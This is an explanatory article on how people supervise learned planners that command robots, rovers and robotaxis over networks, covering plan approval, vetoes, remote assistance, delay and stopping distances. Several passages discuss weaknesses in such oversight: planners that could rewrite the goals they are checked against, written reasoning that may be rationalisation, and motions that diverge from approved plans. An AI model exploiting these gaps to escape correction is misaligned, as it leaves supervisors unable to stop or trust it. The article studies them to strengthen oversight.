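# Human oversight of AI systems that control robots and other machines over networks

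## How a model's command reaches a motor, and what supervisory control is

Telerobotics is the control of robots by people at a distance. Engineers developed it for places that people could not reach safely or cheaply. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz built manipulators that let an operator behind a shielded wall handle radioactive material, and others later applied the idea undersea, in space and in surgery. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual division of labour, in which the human user makes every planning decision and the robot does the mechanical part.

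The remote controller can now be a learned planner, a trained model that chooses a machine's next tasks or movements. It can send its choices over a network to a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. The person then becomes a supervisor, who watches, answers queries, and approves or stops actions instead of steering continuously. How much a supervisor in another city can do depends on where they can intervene between the model's command and the motor, and on how long each step takes.

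### One command, from the data centre to the wheel

Take a wheeled robot in a warehouse. It drives at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, and brakes at 2 m/s², so once the brakes act it stops in half a second and 0.25 m. Its learned planner runs in a data centre. Its supervisor sits in another city and needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react. The latency between supervisor and robot, meaning the time a signal takes from one end to the other, is 150 milliseconds each way. (The robot is invented and its numbers are round ones.)

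Suppose a robot has to fetch a bin from a shelf. The planner receives the instruction, recent camera images and a report of the robot's position. It then sends a command over the network, such as an order to drive to the shelf. Software on the robot turns the destination into a path and the path into wheel speeds. Finally, the local controller, a computer on or beside the machine, turns commands into motor currents many times a second. It compares each wheel's actual speed with its target speed and raises or lowers the current to close the gap. This loop corrects for a heavy bin or a sloping floor without any message leaving the robot.

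Sensor data travel back by several routes. Wheel sensors send readings immediately to the local controller. Images and position reports go to the data centre, where the planner uses them for its next output, and a copy goes to the supervisor's screen. These routes form three feedback loops that run at very different speeds: one inside the machine, one through the data centre and one through the supervisor.

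In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle of sensing, model, controller and actuator. They point out that the world keeps changing while the model computes, so a target that was geometrically right can be out of date before the robot acts on it. If the warehouse planner took one second to get from image to command, the robot at full speed would be a metre past its position in the image. The robot can carry on with earlier actions while the model works out the next ones, but somebody then has to decide when a new observation should cancel the old sequence.

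Engineers add protections on the robot that work no matter who sent the command. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents a motion unless stated conditions hold. For example, one could block all driving while the robot's lifting platform is up. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes a similar safeguard on a remotely driven vehicle. The system left the operator in full control in benign situations but modified or overrode the operator's commands when a collision or rollover threatened. A watchdog is a timer that stops the machine if an expected message does not arrive in time. The machine then enters its safe state, the condition it adopts when control is lost. For the warehouse robot, that means standing still with the brakes on.

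### Readable steps and direct motion

Learned planners come in two kinds, and the difference matters a good deal to a supervisor.

A language model outputs text, which may be a step in plain words ("go to shelf 14") or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and the values to run it with. The model selects from skills that engineers programmed or trained into the robot beforehand. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, such as small changes in the position of an arm and its gripper, without first putting the step into words. As Gao and colleagues note, one model can perform all these functions or designers can divide them among several learned and engineered parts, so a language model may well choose the step and a VLA carry it out.

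A supervisor can judge a readable step before anything moves, for example by checking whether shelf 14 is the right shelf. This makes a decision gate possible, which is a check on a plan's content before the robot executes any of it. A person would learn very little from the stream of numbers a VLA outputs, even with time to read it, but the supervisor can still judge the instruction beforehand and the movement while it happens. An action gate, a check next to the actuators that blocks or alters commands that break a physical limit, still works on a VLA because the speeds and forces it checks are already numbers.

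However, a readable command such as "Pick up the glass jar" doesn't show the supervisor how hard the gripper will squeeze. Gao and colleagues stress that a task's success depends on its physical effects. A plausible description of the action doesn't guarantee those effects.

### Where a person can step in

| Point in the chain | Language model as planner | VLA as planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the planner starts | Set the task, the speed limit, the forbidden areas | The same |
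| After the planner's output, before the robot moves | Read and approve each step | Approve the instruction; the motion commands are unreadable |
| While the robot moves | Watch, pause or stop, and compare the movement with the stated step | Watch, pause or stop, with the video and sensor readings as the main evidence |
| When the machine sends a call for help | Answer the question or take over | The same, if some part of the system detects the trouble and sends the request |
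| After the task | Check the result, reword the instructions | Check the result, keep the record for retraining |

Two recent robots occupy different rows of this table, although neither description depends on a learned planner. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), the system moves to the next step only after a human operator has validated the last one. The operator can order a repeat or take manual control. The robot detects some faults itself and can return to its last known safe state, but the operator is mainly responsible for spotting and handling faults. In *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, the robot runs its mission on its own while the operator sees the planned path and the task list, and can pause or stop it at any time. The robot may also send the operator a question, such as a request to confirm that it has found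 a victim. The operator has to halt the mission before doing anything that the current autonomous behaviour does not support.

The bolting design gives the person the stronger veto, but the machine has to wait at every boundary between steps. That seems reasonable for bolts. For a robot that fetches hundreds of bins a day, the delays would add up, since each approval takes 0.3 seconds of signal travel plus the supervisor's thinking time. Approval also applies only between steps, so once a step is under way, both designs rely on somebody watching and stopping the machine in time.

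### Direct control, supervisory control and the Moon

In direct control, also called teleoperation, a person steers the machine's movements continuously from a distance. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes, while a computer near the machine closes the fast control loop. Niemeyer and colleagues place these at the two ends of a spectrum. Shared control lies between them, with the machine correcting or supplementing the operator's movements. For example, surgical researchers have proposed instruments that automatically follow a beating heart, so that the surgeon can work as if it were still. Many systems mix all three. Remote assistance, where a person answers a machine's question or suggests a course without steering, is towards the supervisory end.

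The idea of supervisory control came out of the communication delay between the Earth and the Moon. When Apollo astronauts spoke to Houston, almost three seconds passed before they heard the acknowledgement, according to ASU News' *New virtual approach to science in space* (2017). Anyone steering a robot arm over that link would see the result of each movement just as late. In the mid-1960s, the engineer William Ferrell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that operators could still work with such a delay, which others had thought impossible, by moving a little, waiting for the picture, and moving again. But the time to finish a task grew with the delay, and for a complex task it could become intolerable.

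To deal with communication delay, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer in the remote machine that could make limited decisions of its own, under supervision from home base. Sheridan, whose later work gave the field most of its vocabulary, adds in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the arrangement helped even on links without delay, because a machine sometimes has to react faster than any distant person can to avoid a collision or a dropped object. The same is true of the warehouse robot.

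McCandlish (1966), a student of Sheridan's, had already tested the idea in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, which simulated a pair of fingers, a block and a hole on a computer screen. The operator could steer the fingers with two knobs or start one of three automatic routines. The first grasped and lifted the block, the second searched for the hole, and the third lowered the block and let go. While a routine ran, the program ignored the knobs. The operator got control back when the routine finished, or could switch it off sooner. The results suggested some advantage for supervision when the task was hard to do directly. The evidence is thin because the subjects were three of McCandlish's friends, but the thesis contains most of the later design. McCandlish also wanted the remote machine to request further instructions when it could not carry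 out an order.

Spaceflight then provided examples across the scale. Commands to NASA's Mars rovers are delayed by several minutes, so operators set the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it. A German experiment with a robot arm on the Space Shuttle in 1993 had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds, too long for the operator to feel the forces on the arm. Its successor on the International Space Station had a delay of about 20 milliseconds, short enough for direct control with force feedback to work.

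Distance alone is a poor guide to which arrangement a machine needs. O'Brien (1996), in *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics*, worked with a robot on a computer network and measured delay against the speed of the machine. A two-second delay is insignificant if the robot takes about half a minute to respond to a command, but overwhelming if it responds in half a second. By that standard, the warehouse robot's 0.3-second round trip is not short, because it is more than half the time the brakes need.

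### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan broke the supervisor's work down into five functions. In the warehouse they would look like this:

- Plan: understand what the robot can do, and settle the goal, the limits and the strategy. The bins must be at the packing table by noon, and the robot must keep out of the aisle where people are working.
- Teach: turn the plan into instructions the machine can execute.
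- Monitor: watch the execution and judge whether it is going as intended.
- Intervene: revise the instructions, stop the robot or take more direct control.
- Learn: draw on what happened to plan better next time.

The functions form loops. The supervisor returns to teaching after an intervention that changes the instructions, and moves on to learning and then planning after a task is finished. Five is a convention, and some lists have six. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, includes a separate function for discovering that the machine has failed or completed its task, and a list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing. These additions are useful because a supervisor can notice a failure without understanding it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing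 a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and the empty gripper looks the same in all three cases.

Sheridan's 1984 report also divides the computing between two places. One computer sits with the person and helps with planning, commands and monitoring. One or more others sit with the task and run the fast control loops. Limited bandwidth or delay separates the two sites. A learned planner in a data centre doesn't quite fit either place, because it is remote from the robot but does much of the planning and teaching that Sheridan gave to the human. The supervisor still sets the task at the start, then mostly monitors and intervenes. This job is probably harder than it sounds, because a supervisor who didn't write the plan must first work out what the machine ought to do next.

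*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) gives an early look at how the supervisor's functions shift in software. The researchers observed 19 experienced developers supervising AI coding agents, programs that plan and write code with considerable freedom. They doubted that Sheridan's framework would fit agents that choose their own methods, because it was based largely on machines that carried out goals or instructions a human had specified. They identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets (the reusable instructions that developers build up). The review stage, in which the developer checks finished work, carries over badly to robots. A developer can often throw away bad code before anyone runs it, but a robot's completed movement has already had its physical effect by the time a supervisor reviews it.

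O'Brien summarises Sheridan's conditions for supervision across a delay. Each task must cover a large enough part of the overall goal, disturbances must not come too fast, and the subordinate machine must be trustworthy. The first two depend on the job and the building, and a learned planner need not change either. The third is harder to meet when the machine's behaviour is learned. McCandlish's routines followed a few fixed rules that anyone could read from a flow chart. Gao and colleagues point out that a skill a robot learns under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. The supervisor has no flow chart that shows in advance which change will cause a failure.

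## Dividing authority between the planner, the machine and the person

When people don't fully trust a planner, they can let it advise and have a person give the commands. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built such a system in 2006 for Robonaut, a five-fingered humanoid robot that NASA developed for work in space. Johnston and Rabe describe the system in *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays*. The supervisor wears a virtual reality helmet and commands the robot with a data glove, with a delay of 2 to 10 seconds. A program called the Task Level Assistant lists the steps to take next.

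The supervisor enters a sequence of goals, such as putting a handrail in a storage box and then pressing a button. The planner has a model of five basic operations and the conditions each requires. It works out the steps from the goals and the state of the robot's arms. For the handrail, the steps are to pick it up, move it over the box and drop it. The program records each step once when the supervisor commands it and again when the robot's confirmation arrives, so the supervisor can command later steps before earlier ones are confirmed. If each step takes five seconds and the communication round trip adds ten, waiting for every confirmation would make the job take three times as long.

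The assistant has no authority of its own. When the robot loses the use of an arm, the assistant notifies the supervisor that the plan no longer works, but it produces a new plan only on request. Johnston and Rabe call this the principle of "no surprises". The new plan starts from the last state the robot confirmed and ignores any later steps the supervisor had commanded. They had tested all this only in a testbed with two handrails, a box and a button, and had yet to run it on the real robot.

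When a learned planner commands the robot, the roles swap and the person checks the planner's commands. Parts of the older design then stop working because they rely on assumptions about the human who used to give the commands.

### What the older designs assume about the commander

People issue commands slowly. The Robonaut assistant sets no limit on how far ahead the supervisor may work, and it hardly needs one, since a person using a data glove won't get very far. In Johnston and Rabe's sample screen, the supervisor is two steps ahead. A fast learned planner could queue hundreds of steps in ten seconds, and if the first one failed, the rest would be based on a situation that never came about. Step-by-step approval, displays of pending commands, and logs meant for human review all depend on commands arriving at a human pace. Some learned planners are slow enough for these methods, but a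 vision-language-action model (VLA) issues its stream of small movements too quickly.

The assistant also treats the supervisor's intent as known. It treats any action that isn't next on the list as a slip and, on request, plans a way back to the original goals. Supervisors who change their minds are supposed to change the goals too. This is reasonable for a person, but a learned planner may depart from a plan because of an error, a misread instruction or a sensible reaction to something in the camera image. If the planner can also edit the goals, it may change them to fit what it is already doing, and comparing its actions with the goals will then detect nothing. Any monitor of this kind needs goals that the supervisor sets and the planner can't rewrite.

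Human commanders are accountable, and companies that run driverless vehicles still rely heavily on this for their remote staff. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, links every remote session to the user ID of the specialist who handled it. Waymo, which runs the largest service discussed here, withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Nobody can discipline a learned planner in this way. Engineers can retrain it, restore an earlier version and test each release, but that is quality control of a product. Some designs let operators bypass a protection if they take responsibility for doing so. These designs should not offer the same bypass to a planner, because a planner cannot take responsibility.

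Finally, the older designs assume that a command comes only from the judgement of the person at the controls, so identifying that person is enough to establish where the command came from. A learned planner's output depends on everything in its input, including text that happens to be in a camera image and results that other software returns. Secure login and encryption can establish that a command came from the right planner, but not that it reflects only the supervisor's instructions. Human operators also act on bad information, but a person who sees "drive to the loading dock" on a wall doesn't normally take it for an order.

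### Approving each plan

If a person approves each plan, they have the last word before anything moves, and when nobody answers, the machine stays where it is.

Having people review a plan before the machine carries it out suits Mars, where a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive and the time spent on a review matters comparatively little. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), vision-language models planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, one of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and one of 246 metres two days later. The models used images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground to produce waypoints, the fixed locations at which the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

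Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the company's model wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that engineers had developed for earlier rovers. The JPL engineers could therefore review the route in a familiar form, and they made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that the model had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. JPL's announcement describes the route as planned "without the input of human route planners", which seems to be true only of the draft. Anthropic has an interest in telling this story well, but the corrections don't flatter its model, so they are probably real. The reviewers had a readable plan, enough time and some information that the planner lacked. The extra information is easy to overlook, but a reviewer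 who sees only what the planner saw is less likely to catch its mistakes.

Plans for a robot arm can also be readable. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun et al., 2025) compares two formats. In the first, a language model chooses a sequence of tool calls. In the second, the model translates the request into PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation for a starting state, a goal and the possible actions, and a conventional solver searches for the steps. The researchers wrote the robot's capabilities into the system beforehand. If the model invents an impossible goal, the solver finds no plan and the arm doesn't move. With either format, the user can revise the plan before the robot carries it out, for example by asking for two actions in the opposite order.

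Sangchai and colleagues ran 65 trials on 13 tasks. The tool-call version succeeded every time. The PDDL version succeeded 91% of the time, and its failures were tied to faulty PDDL from the model. Steps took about seven seconds on average in both versions, a pace a person can follow. The solver guarantees only that a plan is logically valid, so it would pass a valid plan to fetch the wrong object. The researchers call a readable plan essential for preventing invented actions, but they report only success rates and times, not how many bad plans a human reviewer caught, which matters most for oversight.

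A VLA that emits motion directly gives the reviewer no such plan. Some newer VLAs write a short text plan before they move, but *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the movements often don't follow the plan. On familiar tasks, the model's written plans were correct 100% of the time, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the text correctly named the soup as the next thing to pick up, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. A supervisor who had correctly approved that plan would still have got the wrong result.

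Wu and colleagues' solution is to generate several candidate movements from the same written plan, simulate each one, and have a second model choose the outcome that best fits the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by more on some unfamiliar ones. The method requires a good simulation of the scene, and the model that checks the outcomes is itself learned. Still, a supervisor could look at the same simulated outcomes, and approving those would be better than approving the written plan.

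The reasons a model writes for its actions may also be unreliable. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared a driving model before and after further training on 200 road scenes. An annotator judged whether each version's written reasoning fitted the scene. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to an expert driver's even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The study was small and found a weak, inconclusive link between the quality of the reasoning and that of the path, which doesn't prove that the text is irrelevant.

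Their logical argument is stronger. A model's text can match both the scene and the movement and still be a rationalisation, because the model may have computed the movement by some other route. Suppose the text gives a fallen tree as the reason for changing lanes. Researchers using a benchmark can test this by removing the tree from the image and seeing whether the model still changes lanes, but a supervisor with a live plan on the screen usually can't.

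With a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the person can approve only the instruction, a preview of the outcome if one exists, and limits on area, speed, force and running time, not the robot's specific movements. The limits are probably the most dependable of these, since an action gate can enforce them whatever the model's text contains.

### Monitoring with a veto

Under a veto, the machine acts unless the person objects. The person has final authority in principle, but can use it only if they notice a problem in time.

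The main weakness of a veto is that the machine proceeds unless the supervisor objects. If the supervisor is absent, the machine runs unsupervised and its behaviour doesn't reveal this, whereas under plan approval the work would only be delayed. Designers can reverse the default by making permission expire, so that the robot goes to its safe state unless the supervisor regularly confirms that they are present. However, a supervisor can press a confirmation button without paying attention to the robot.

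A veto works without a readable plan, so it is the obvious choice for a VLA, but it has to be quick. In Sangchai and colleagues' experiment, the arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop after a spoken command, not including the time the user needs to see the problem and speak.

Companies that run robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry passengers, generally don't rely on a veto. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) denies that the company's remote staff continuously monitor vehicles. They could hardly have done so with about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its remote staff monitor the fleet, but they give guidance only when a vehicle requests it.

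### Answering the machine's questions

Most robotaxi companies use this arrangement, a form of remote assistance. When the vehicle meets an ambiguous situation, its driving system requests help. At Waymo, an available agent with the right certification receives the request, looks at the scene, and sends back information or a suggested path. The driving system uses the answer or rejects it, and the agent returns to a general pool. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend.

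The vehicle makes the final decision. Waymo's letter to the US Senate inquiry described below gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The companies' letters contain little about how much of each driving system is learned, so they are better evidence about authority rules than about learned planners.

Motional and May Mobility add a form of plan approval. Motional's car stops, then sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two successive lane changes to get round a blockage. According to Motional's *Smart Choices*, the car has usually generated several options by then and needs a person to confirm one. May Mobility's agents can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Unlike the engineers' approval on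 Mars, an agent's approval is not final, because the driving system checks the surroundings again when it carries out the plan and won't proceed if something is in the way.

What happens when nobody answers differs a little between companies:

- Aurora's truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.
- Motional's car remains in a minimal risk condition, the safe state of a self-driving vehicle, if remote help can't resolve the situation. The company may then send staff to the car.
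- Waymo's car keeps driving or looks for a place to pull over. The company claims that its driving system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has even replied.

Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the people who give Waymo's cars such answers are remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they aren't full teleoperators. Waymo's defence is that the car can reject an answer. How well this protects against mistakes depends on the kind of answer. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, so the car can reject the path. But the car asks for help because it lacks context, such as whether a road is closed, and it has little to check that information against. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The person therefore often has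 the final say on how to interpret the scene, even though the car may have the final say on avoiding collisions.

Another gap in the arrangement is that only the vehicle can start the exchange. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) identifies this as a limit when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention. A car that hasn't recognised a problem won't send a request about it. Waymo has a separate US team that responds to collisions and deals with the police, and Tesla passengers can also request help, but neither is the same as having somebody watch the road.

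### Taking direct control

In direct control, the person decides how the machine moves, within any limits the machine enforces. Of the seven companies that answered the Senate inquiry, only Tesla said it allows its operators to drive vehicles remotely. Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can request help | The vehicle | The vehicle or a passenger |
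| What the remote person may send | Information, advice, suggested paths | Advice, changes of path or destination, short nudges forward or back, door locking, system reboots |
| What the vehicle may refuse | Any advice or path | Direct control, which the driving system has to grant |
| Fastest movement under a remote person's command | 2 mph, over a short distance at fixed steering angles | 10 mph |
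| When the company allows it | To get a stopped car off a high-speed road and onto the shoulder | As a last resort, after all other interventions |
| Use so far | Never outside training | Not disclosed |

Waymo's shoulder tool lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, and it is arguably closer to pushing a stalled car than to steering one, but even a strict "advice only" rule needed an exception for it.

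Tesla justifies remote driving by saying that an operator can move a car stuck in a bad position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to arrive. This is a real advantage, because a car that rejects every suggestion, or can't carry any of them out, stays where it is, possibly in a live traffic lane. But remote driving also gives a mistaken operator, or an intruder, a new way to move the car. Aurora argues that because its truck accepts no remote steering, braking or acceleration, an outsider can't drive it remotely either. Which risk is larger depends on how often cars get stuck and how often operators err, and the companies have published neither number.

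If no operator is available, Tesla's car has to wait. It is more dangerous if an operator stops responding after taking over, because the car may be moving with nobody driving it. Tesla requires a good connection and healthy vehicle systems before the car accepts commands, but its letter doesn't describe what the car does if the link fails during a manoeuvre. The letter is also unclear about the car's speed at handover, giving 2 mph or less in one passage and a standstill in another.

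Handing control back to a learned planner is probably the difficult step, because the planner may still hold a plan from before the person took over, even though the robot has since moved. It still makes sense to follow Robonaut's rule, which is to discard what the software expected and plan again from the last state the robot confirmed.

### What the Senate inquiry asked, and what the companies withheld

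Most of these details are public because US senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked companies for them. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked, among other things, whether remote staff may drive, where they work, what qualifications they hold, how often vehicles need them and whether they had contributed to any crash. His staff sent follow-up questions, and on 31 March his office published its findings together with the companies' letters. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the resulting report, relies almost entirely on what the companies chose to tell him and describes no inspection of control rooms or session logs.

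It is also a political document, written by one senator's office rather than a committee, and it uses campaign language ("a stunning lack of transparency"). On the day of publication, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing legislation and had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. Markey is a Democrat, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a Republican representative, Buddy Carter, also raised concerns about remote staff, some of whom work for Waymo from the Philippines.

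The letters are public and mostly support the report, though its claim that latency varied between companies rests partly on the follow-up correspondence. The report's claim that every company gave an assurance that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice looks too broad. Six of the letters contain something like this. Tesla's letter lists limits on remote commands but makes no general promise to reject bad advice, although Tesla may have made one in the follow-up correspondence.

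The most important finding is that no company disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential, along with their internal policies and the details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla left the question about frequency out of its letter, and Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but without a total this doesn't show how often its cars request help. Motional also stated that remote assistance had played no role in any crash or near miss, which none of the others did as plainly.

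Waymo reasonably argues that the raw number of requests would mislead, since its cars resolve most of them alone. But it also withheld another figure Markey had asked for, the proportion of sessions that led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would leave out the requests that needed no answer.

None of the 14 questions covered how often vehicles reject the advice they receive, or how often they accept wrong advice. Those two rates would test the companies' central safety claim more directly than anything in the report.

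## How delay limits what a remote person can prevent

A supervisor with full authority to stop a machine can still act too late because of delay. Since the 1960s, engineers have studied how delay affects remote operators and have found ways for them to work well even when the picture arrives several seconds late. Most of these methods require the machine and its surroundings to stay still while the operator catches up.

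### Moving and then waiting

Ferrell (1965) reports in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators spontaneously adopted a stop-and-go method under delay, called "move-and-wait" in the paper. They used it so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from trials without delay. The predicted time is roughly the undelayed time plus one delay for every wait. With a 3.5-second delay, a 20-second task with five waits would take about 37.5 seconds.

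Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could copy most movements of a human arm and hand. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran one videotape through two recorders 67 cm apart, the first recording and the second playing back. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay mattered most during final positioning, which needed the most precision.

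Much shorter delays have the same effect. Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, tested four people at NASA on a simulated arm with delays of up to two seconds. They gave up continuous steering at 0.25 seconds, the shortest delay in the test. Task time rose linearly with the delay, but accuracy didn't fall, perhaps partly because Pennington had told them to put accuracy before speed.

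Move-and-wait takes longer but improves accuracy, and it works because the peg and the hole stay still while the person waits. It also requires the person to decide when the arm moves, whereas a learned planner can send its next command before the supervisor has seen the result of the last one. Having the supervisor approve each step restores the wait, along with the extra time Ferrell measured. Step-by-step approval doesn't help much on a road, where traffic keeps moving while the supervisor looks at the picture.

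### Why delayed force feedback makes an arm unstable

Many telerobots let the operator feel what the remote arm touches. In the simplest design that Niemeyer and colleagues describe, the system pulls the operator's handle and the remote arm toward matching positions, as if a spring and a damper connected them. When the arm meets a wall and the handle keeps moving, the spring stretches and the operator feels resistance.

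With a delay, each end responds to where the other end used to be. Suppose the operator pushes the arm against a wall and then starts to pull back. The force from the contact reaches the operator's hand when it is already retreating, so it pushes the hand further back. The arm then copies this larger movement, again late. Each late force can add energy, and the arm may start to oscillate even though the operator only wanted to hold it still.

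Engineers deal with this through passivity. A passive system can only give out energy that it stored at the start or has received since. Two passive systems connected together form another passive system, and a feedback loop between them is stable. Engineers can check that each part they build is passive, which helps because nobody can write an exact model of the operator's arm or of an unknown wall. The mechanical arms are passive, and so are controllers that behave like springs and dampers. A delayed link that carries ordinary position and force signals may not be passive, because the power entering one end doesn't match the power leaving the other.

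One remedy is to add damping, which resists motion. For a constant delay, the spring-like design is passive if

B > K(τ₁ + τ₂)/2

where B is the added damping, K is the stiffness of the spring, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the delays in the two directions. With a fairly soft spring of 100 newtons per metre and 150 milliseconds each way, B has to exceed 15. An operator moving the handle at half a metre per second would then feel a drag of at least 7.5 newtons, about the weight of a 750-gram bag of flour. At one second each way, the drag would be 50 newtons. The designer can soften the spring instead, but then the operator feels contact less clearly.

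Wave variables solve the problem in the signals themselves. Instead of sending velocity ẋ and force F, the two ends send mixtures of them:

u = (bẋ + F)/√(2b) and v = (bẋ − F)/√(2b)

Here u travels towards the robot, v travels back, and b is a constant that the designer chooses. The power passing through the link is force times velocity, which equals ½u² − ½v². Neither squared term can be negative, so each signal carries energy only in its own direction. A delay holds this energy back but doesn't create any, so the link stays passive however long the delay is. The designer still has to compromise when choosing b, because a large value conveys contact forces strongly but makes the handle feel heavy, and a small value does the opposite.

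Internet connections delay messages by varying amounts and lose some of them. Some newer controllers handle this by keeping an account of energy. A controller can apply a force only if its account holds enough energy, and it deducts any energy it sends to the other end before sending it. If the message gets lost, the system as a whole has less energy, which is harmless.

All these results concern control loops that include a human hand. They show how to keep energy from building up until the arm shakes, assuming that the things the arm touches don't have motors of their own. An arm could meet every condition above and move smoothly while doing the wrong task, such as handing somebody the wrong bottle. A supervisor who reads a plan or presses a stop button exchanges no mechanical energy with the robot, so proving that the link is passive doesn't show that a supervised planner is safe. The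 mathematics is still useful in the arm's local controller and when a supervisor takes direct control with force feedback.

### Showing where the robot will be

A predictive display shows the operator where the robot will be once it has carried out the commands already sent. A computer predicts this position by running the commands through a model of the robot. The idea is nearly as old as move-and-wait. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966), thirty people followed a course at 2 to 5 mph with their commands delayed by 2.6 seconds, about the time a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back.

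Sixty years later, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, tried to find out which part of the prediction actually helps. They had 24 novices steer a simulated wheeled robot with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, and compared three displays with plain delayed video:

- A path display drew the robot's expected course. It shortened task times, lowered the mental load that people reported, and reduced move-and-wait.
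- An envelope display added the furthest that rough ground or wheel slip might push the robot off that course. It lowered the reported load but didn't significantly improve performance.
- A network display showed when each command would take effect. It had no measurable effect.

Knowing where the robot will go seems to help more than knowing when. At longer delays, though, Pennington's subjects found it useful to see an arrow confirming that the computer had received their input, so timing information may still offer some reassurance.

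These displays predict the result of commands the operator has chosen. When a supervisor is watching a learned planner, the planner chooses the commands, so the display would have to get the pending movements from it. That works reasonably well when a language model has commanded the robot to drive to a shelf, because software on the robot can supply the whole path. A VLA may have planned only a short stretch ahead and may change it after the next image. A model of the robot also can't predict that a person will walk out from behind the shelf.

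In *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011) combined predictive displays with two other measures on a bomb-disposal robot. They limited the commanded speed according to the latency and added an emergency stop that triggered when the operator's commands and the video were out of phase. Lowering the speed shortens the distance the robot covers before a person can stop it.

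### The distance before a remote stop

For a robot moving at speed v, the distance it travels between the appearance of a hazard and a complete standstill is

d = v(t_view + t_person + t_return + t_controller) + v²/2a

The four times are how long the picture takes to reach the supervisor, how long the supervisor takes to notice and react, how long the stop command takes to return, and how long the local controller takes to apply the brakes. The robot travels at full speed throughout. The last term is the braking distance at deceleration a.

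The warehouse robot in the earlier example moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Latency is 0.15 seconds each way, and the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If the robot's controller takes another 0.10 seconds, the robot travels 1.9 metres before the brakes act and 0.25 metres while braking, a total of 2.15 metres. If a sensor on the robot triggers the stop instead, only the controller time and the braking distance remain, and the robot stops in 0.35 metres, ignoring the sensor's own response time.

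| Change to the warehouse robot | Stopping distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.15 m |
| Network with no delay at all | 1.85 m |
| Supervisor reacts twice as fast | 1.40 m |
| Robot drives at half speed | 1.01 m |
| Onboard sensor triggers the stop | 0.35 m |

The person's reaction accounts for 1.5 metres, or 70% of the total, and the network for 0.3 metres. If somebody steps out one metre ahead, a remote supervisor can prevent a collision only if the robot is driving at 0.49 m/s or less. Eliminating network delay would raise that limit to 0.57 m/s, while an onboard sensor would raise it to 1.8 m/s. These figures assume that the supervisor is watching the right robot. If they look at another screen for five seconds, the warehouse robot travels another five metres.

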